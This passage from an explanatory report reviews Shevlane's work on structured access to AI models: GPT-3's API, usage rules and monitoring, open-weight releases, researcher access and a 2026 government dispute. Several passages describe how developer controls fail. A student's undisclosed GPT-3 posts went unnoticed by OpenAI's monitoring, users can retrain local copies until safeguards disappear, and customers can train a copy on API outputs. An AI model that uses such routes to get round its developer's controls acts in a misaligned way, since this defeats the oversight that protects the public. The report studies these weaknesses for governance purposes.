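DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has since given the same motive. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore" because of commercial pressure. He called this a shame but understandable, and said slower progress might be a good thing.

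Younger companies publish little. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports on a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University of 317 private AI companies that had each been worth over $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper, and together they produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI had around 4,500 employees, of whom eight had led five or more papers. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, so it understates how much these companies disclose. One researcher quoted in the article explained that drug companies can publish safely because patents protect them, while AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google, for example, has not been paid for the design behind today's language models, which it published in 2017.

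AI companies do keep some things private for safety reasons. Among research findings, the clearest case is the cryptography results that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in late 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that employees of both companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that the two companies also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets.

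The motive matters because it affects which papers go unpublished. A company that hides a new training method from its rivals may also slow the spread of a dangerous ability, intentionally or not. But hiding a study of its own model's faults protects only the company, and deprives governments and academics of the knowledge they would need to play their part in Shevlane's plan.

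## Evidence from deployed models: the GPT-3 interface and structured access

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and began selling access to the model the following month. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, and customers used it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which let their own software send text to GPT-3 and receive its continuation. Users could often set it a new task just by giving examples. For instance, they could enter an English word with its French translation, then a second English word to translate.

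Shevlane interprets the API as a two-part strategy against misuse. First, no equivalent model can be freely available, because users could then avoid OpenAI's rules. Second, OpenAI has to permit harmless uses while stopping harmful ones. He does not claim that OpenAI planned it this way. The API began in early 2020 as an internal tool that let more staff experiment with the model. They soon realised it might be good enough to sell, and OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $1 billion, had some reason to make money.

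### Computing cost as a barrier

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, 124 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ used for GPT-2. (A footnote in the thesis mistakenly gives GPT-2's figure as GPT-3's.) The computing power for training cost an estimated $5 million. The design had changed little since GPT-2, so a would-be copier mainly lacked computing power.

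Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, now wanted to copy GPT-3 and publish it. He thought researchers needed to study the inside of such models before more dangerous ones arrived. GPT-2 had fitted on a single chip, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which he thought would take five to ten good engineers. He worked with a volunteer group called EleutherAI. Google gave the group free computing power, as it had for the GPT-2 copies, but could not spare enough. The volunteers were about to give up in December 2020 when CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company, offered to buy chips and let them train the model on them if they tested the hardware in return. A global chip shortage then delayed the chips.

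The model's size also reduced the pressure on OpenAI to release it. Leahy estimated that just running GPT-3 would require hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, so for most people the API was the easiest way to use it. Developers also had less need for their own copy because they could adapt the model by writing examples instead of retraining it.

OpenAI's restrictions could still work if other companies had similar models, provided those companies also restricted their use. Cohere and AI21 sold access to similar models under similar rules. (In AI21's terms of use, AI21's name often linked to OpenAI's charter.) DeepMind, Huawei and others kept their models private. In February 2022 Shevlane found no open equivalent of GPT-3, but two appeared within five months.

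| Release | Model | Parameters | Who could have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | EleutherAI's first large model | 6 billion | Anyone |
| February 2022 | EleutherAI's second | 20 billion | Anyone |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, from Meta | 175 billion | Researchers who applied, for non-commercial use |
| July 2022 | BLOOM, from BigScience | 176 billion | Anyone, under a licence that forbade certain harmful uses |

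BigScience was a collaboration of researchers organised by the company Hugging Face, and the French government provided its computing power. Its licence gave it some legal standing against misuse, but BigScience had no way to see what people did with their copies.

The barrier therefore lasted about two years, compared with four to seven months for GPT-2. Cameron, the senior OpenAI employee, had expected "a year, at best". Another employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, thought the barrier would grow if training runs cost billions of dollars, because nobody would get that much computing as a favour. But Shevlane noted that the barrier also depended on whether other wealthy organisations chose to release their models. The cost of training had delayed a group of volunteers but did not stop Meta or the French state.

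The gap in 2026 is much shorter. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of model capability, compared with three months in its previous estimate. The gap is larger in hacking, where Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model in October matched closed models from the spring.

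These figures are not strictly comparable with the two years for GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure measures how long it took for somebody to release a model of the same size, whereas the recent estimates measure how long open models take to reach the same test scores. The recent estimates also leave out models that companies have not released. Still, they suggest that Robin has been wrong about the barrier so far. Training has become far more expensive, but several companies that can afford it give away their models' weights.

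### Deciding what people may do

OpenAI's control over individual uses was new for a research model. The company published detailed rules for applications built on GPT-3, prohibiting political uses, targeted advertising, posting to social media and uses in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. Developers had to get approval before launching a product. OpenAI would reject a product that gave its users full access to the model, since they could then use it for anything. It sometimes asked developers to make changes, such as requiring users to log in.

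After launch, OpenAI staff sometimes borrowed a login and tried to misuse the product. OpenAI relied mostly on software to monitor use, because by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. For example, it built a tool to recognise political text so that it could detect election propaganda.

In April 2021, OpenAI's monitoring showed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. The game's makers added a filter at OpenAI's request. Players complained about their privacy and about false alarms, including one over an "8-year-old laptop". Robin told Shevlane that OpenAI had prepared for political misuse but had not expected this kind.

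OpenAI's monitoring missed some misuse. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, got a doctoral student with access to GPT-3 to run his requests. For two weeks he posted self-help articles by GPT-3 as if a person had written them, about one a day, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. He stopped by choice, not because OpenAI had noticed. OpenAI could see only the text, and as Porr pointed out, nothing in the text showed that it was misuse. That depended on where he posted it and on his not disclosing that GPT-3 had written it.

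Even so, Shevlane considers the API a much better tool than staged release, for two reasons. The first is that OpenAI could judge each application separately. When it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, it held them back from novelists and propagandists alike. The second is that it could change its mind. Nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded, but OpenAI could forbid a use of GPT-3 that turned out badly. It could therefore offer the largest version immediately and adjust the rules as it learned. (It also had a reason not to adjust them too much, since banning a type of product would hurt paying customers.)

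Shevlane explains both advantages by saying that a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who shares it as information has to decide how much to release, and no amount is right. Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because it worried about offensive replies. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole thing. An API avoids this problem by letting people use the model as a tool without giving them the information.

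The change also affected which risks OpenAI considered. Its rules for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis and sorting tweets by political opinion, neither of which had featured in the debate over GPT-2, although GPT-2 could probably have done much the same. This is some of the best support for Shevlane's claim that people consider the risks they have the means to control. He admits that the difference could also be because GPT-3 was more capable and OpenAI had had longer to think.

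### The ideas in the paper

Some researchers thought OpenAI was guarding the wrong thing, because the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's related work on "scaling laws", which describe how much a model improves with more computing, data and parameters, showed every laboratory that making models bigger worked. Leahy attributed 99.9% of the damage to the paper's publication. He compared the situation to the atomic bomb, whose only real secret, according to a common saying, was that it could be built.

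OpenAI's researchers had worried about this too. Besides delaying the paper, they tried to make it "really big" and "dull" to avoid attention, and they did not announce it on the company's blog. The API undid much of this effort by making GPT-3 famous. Searches for its name peaked in late July 2020, nearly two months after the paper appeared, when early customers showed it writing working computer code.

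Shevlane largely accepts the objection. He says OpenAI had close control over the model but none over the ideas behind it, and he compares the API to the drunk man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. Nobody has found a way to let people use an idea without revealing it to them.

How much harm the GPT-3 paper did depends on how soon others would have learned the same lesson. Shevlane thinks OpenAI reached GPT-3 perhaps a year or two before the general trend in computing would have brought researchers there. If so, publishing the paper may have sped others up by about as much as withholding the weights delayed them. This comparison is rough, because GPT-2 had already pointed in the same direction and customers would have seen what GPT-3 could do even without a paper. Publishing also made withholding the weights less effective, because the API works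 as a control only while there is no open equivalent, and the paper gave Meta and BigScience a reason to build one and much of the method.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned the example of GPT-3 into a general proposal. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The developer must prevent people from using the system harmfully, intentionally or not, and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Laboratories that make DNA for customers similarly check that an order could not be used in a biological weapon.

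A developer can build some restrictions into a model, but can often achieve more by controlling who uses it and for what. To keep a language model from diagnosing patients, for example, the developer could remove medical text from the training data, but it would be simpler to turn away customers who want to offer diagnoses.

The second requirement is the main reason cloud services, where the model runs on the developer's computers, suit structured access. Someone with their own copy can retrain it until a safeguard disappears. Researchers have tried to prevent this, for instance by adding weights that have no effect unless someone changes them, in which case the model performs badly, or by making the model work properly only with a secret key. Shevlane calls protecting local copies "an uphill struggle", though it may be necessary for systems such as self-driving cars, which cannot rely on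 an internet connection. Cloud users have no copy to modify, but they could still train a new model on the answers they receive, which is one reason OpenAI limited how much each customer could use GPT-3.

A developer can also give some people more access than others. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The company first offered it to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

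### Power and commercial interest

One objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide what everyone else may do with AI, even though they make money from selling it and don't have to explain their decisions to the public. Shevlane gives two replies.

Governments can regulate the companies that provide access to models, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. The thesis argues that this would be easier than regulating open models. The European Union's draft AI Act placed duties on the "provider" who puts a system on the market. If a research group publishes a model and another company turns it into a product, the group that chose the training data may escape those duties. With an API, a regulator can go to one company that sees thousands of applications. Cameron told Shevlane that small companies like OpenAI should not be making these decisions but had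 to because there was no decent regulation.

The other reply is that open release does not distribute power as its supporters suppose. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. Those who already have power may also benefit most. For example, making handcuffs widely available helps the police, because they are allowed to arrest people, and employees cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor their boss.

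The second reply is a good answer to the claim that openness is democratic in itself. But it does not show that companies will use their power well, and open release at least frees people from needing a company's permission. The strength of the first reply depends on the quality of the regulation. Until governments act, a company with a commercial interest both writes the rules and decides whether its own customers have broken them. Shevlane suggests that a neutral third party could take over these decisions, or that a central organisation could host models for many developers and set common rules.

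### Research through an interface

Scientists also complained that they could not study GPT-3 properly through an API, and BigScience gave this as a reason for building its own model. Researchers could not inspect the weights or the activity of individual neurons, and they could modify the model only by training it further on OpenAI's terms. They could not search the training data, so when GPT-3 seemed to do something new, they could not rule out that it had copied the answer from the internet. They had no access to versions from partway through training, and quotas limited how many experiments they could run.

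Shevlane agrees with much of this but thinks the critics underrate the API. Researchers used it to test GPT-3 on school mathematics and measure how often it repeated common falsehoods, and they found that it was biased against Muslims. By late 2020 more than 15 universities had joined OpenAI's academic programme, compared with four outside institutions for GPT-2. Customers got much better code out of GPT-3 than OpenAI's staff had managed. Robin added that researchers who study the inner workings of models still had plenty to learn from small ones, which they could download. Leahy disagreed, and thought nearly everything interesting about GPT-3 happened inside it, before it produced any text.

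The critics' case grew stronger in January 2024, when OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models. Outsiders can no longer repeat those experiments, whereas anyone with the hardware can still run BLOOM. Being able to withdraw a model is one of the main safety advantages of structured access, but it conflicts with scientists' need to check earlier results.

Shevlane wanted developers to give researchers much more access. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the 2022 paper, he proposes that researchers submit code for the developer to run on a private model and receive only the results. He also asks for versions of the model from earlier in training, and for special logins that give researchers deeper access than customers have. Governments could require developers to let outsiders study their widely used models.

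In late 2026 two companies gave a few outsiders deeper access. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

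Those six people probably have more access than Shevlane asked for. But he wanted access that many academics could use to study questions of their own choosing, and these arrangements cover a handful of organisations that the companies picked. The evaluators also examine risks and do not decide which uses to allow, so they are not the neutral third party he had in mind. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers.

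### When the government objects to the rules

Shevlane expected that governments might one day tell companies which uses to forbid, but in 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for forbidding some. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

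The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Structured access depends on that ability. Shevlane had suggested that developers could use it to refuse governments that want AI for political repression, but a government that is both a customer and a regulator can heavily penalize a developer for refusing. It can also use an open-weight model, whose developer has no way to refuse.
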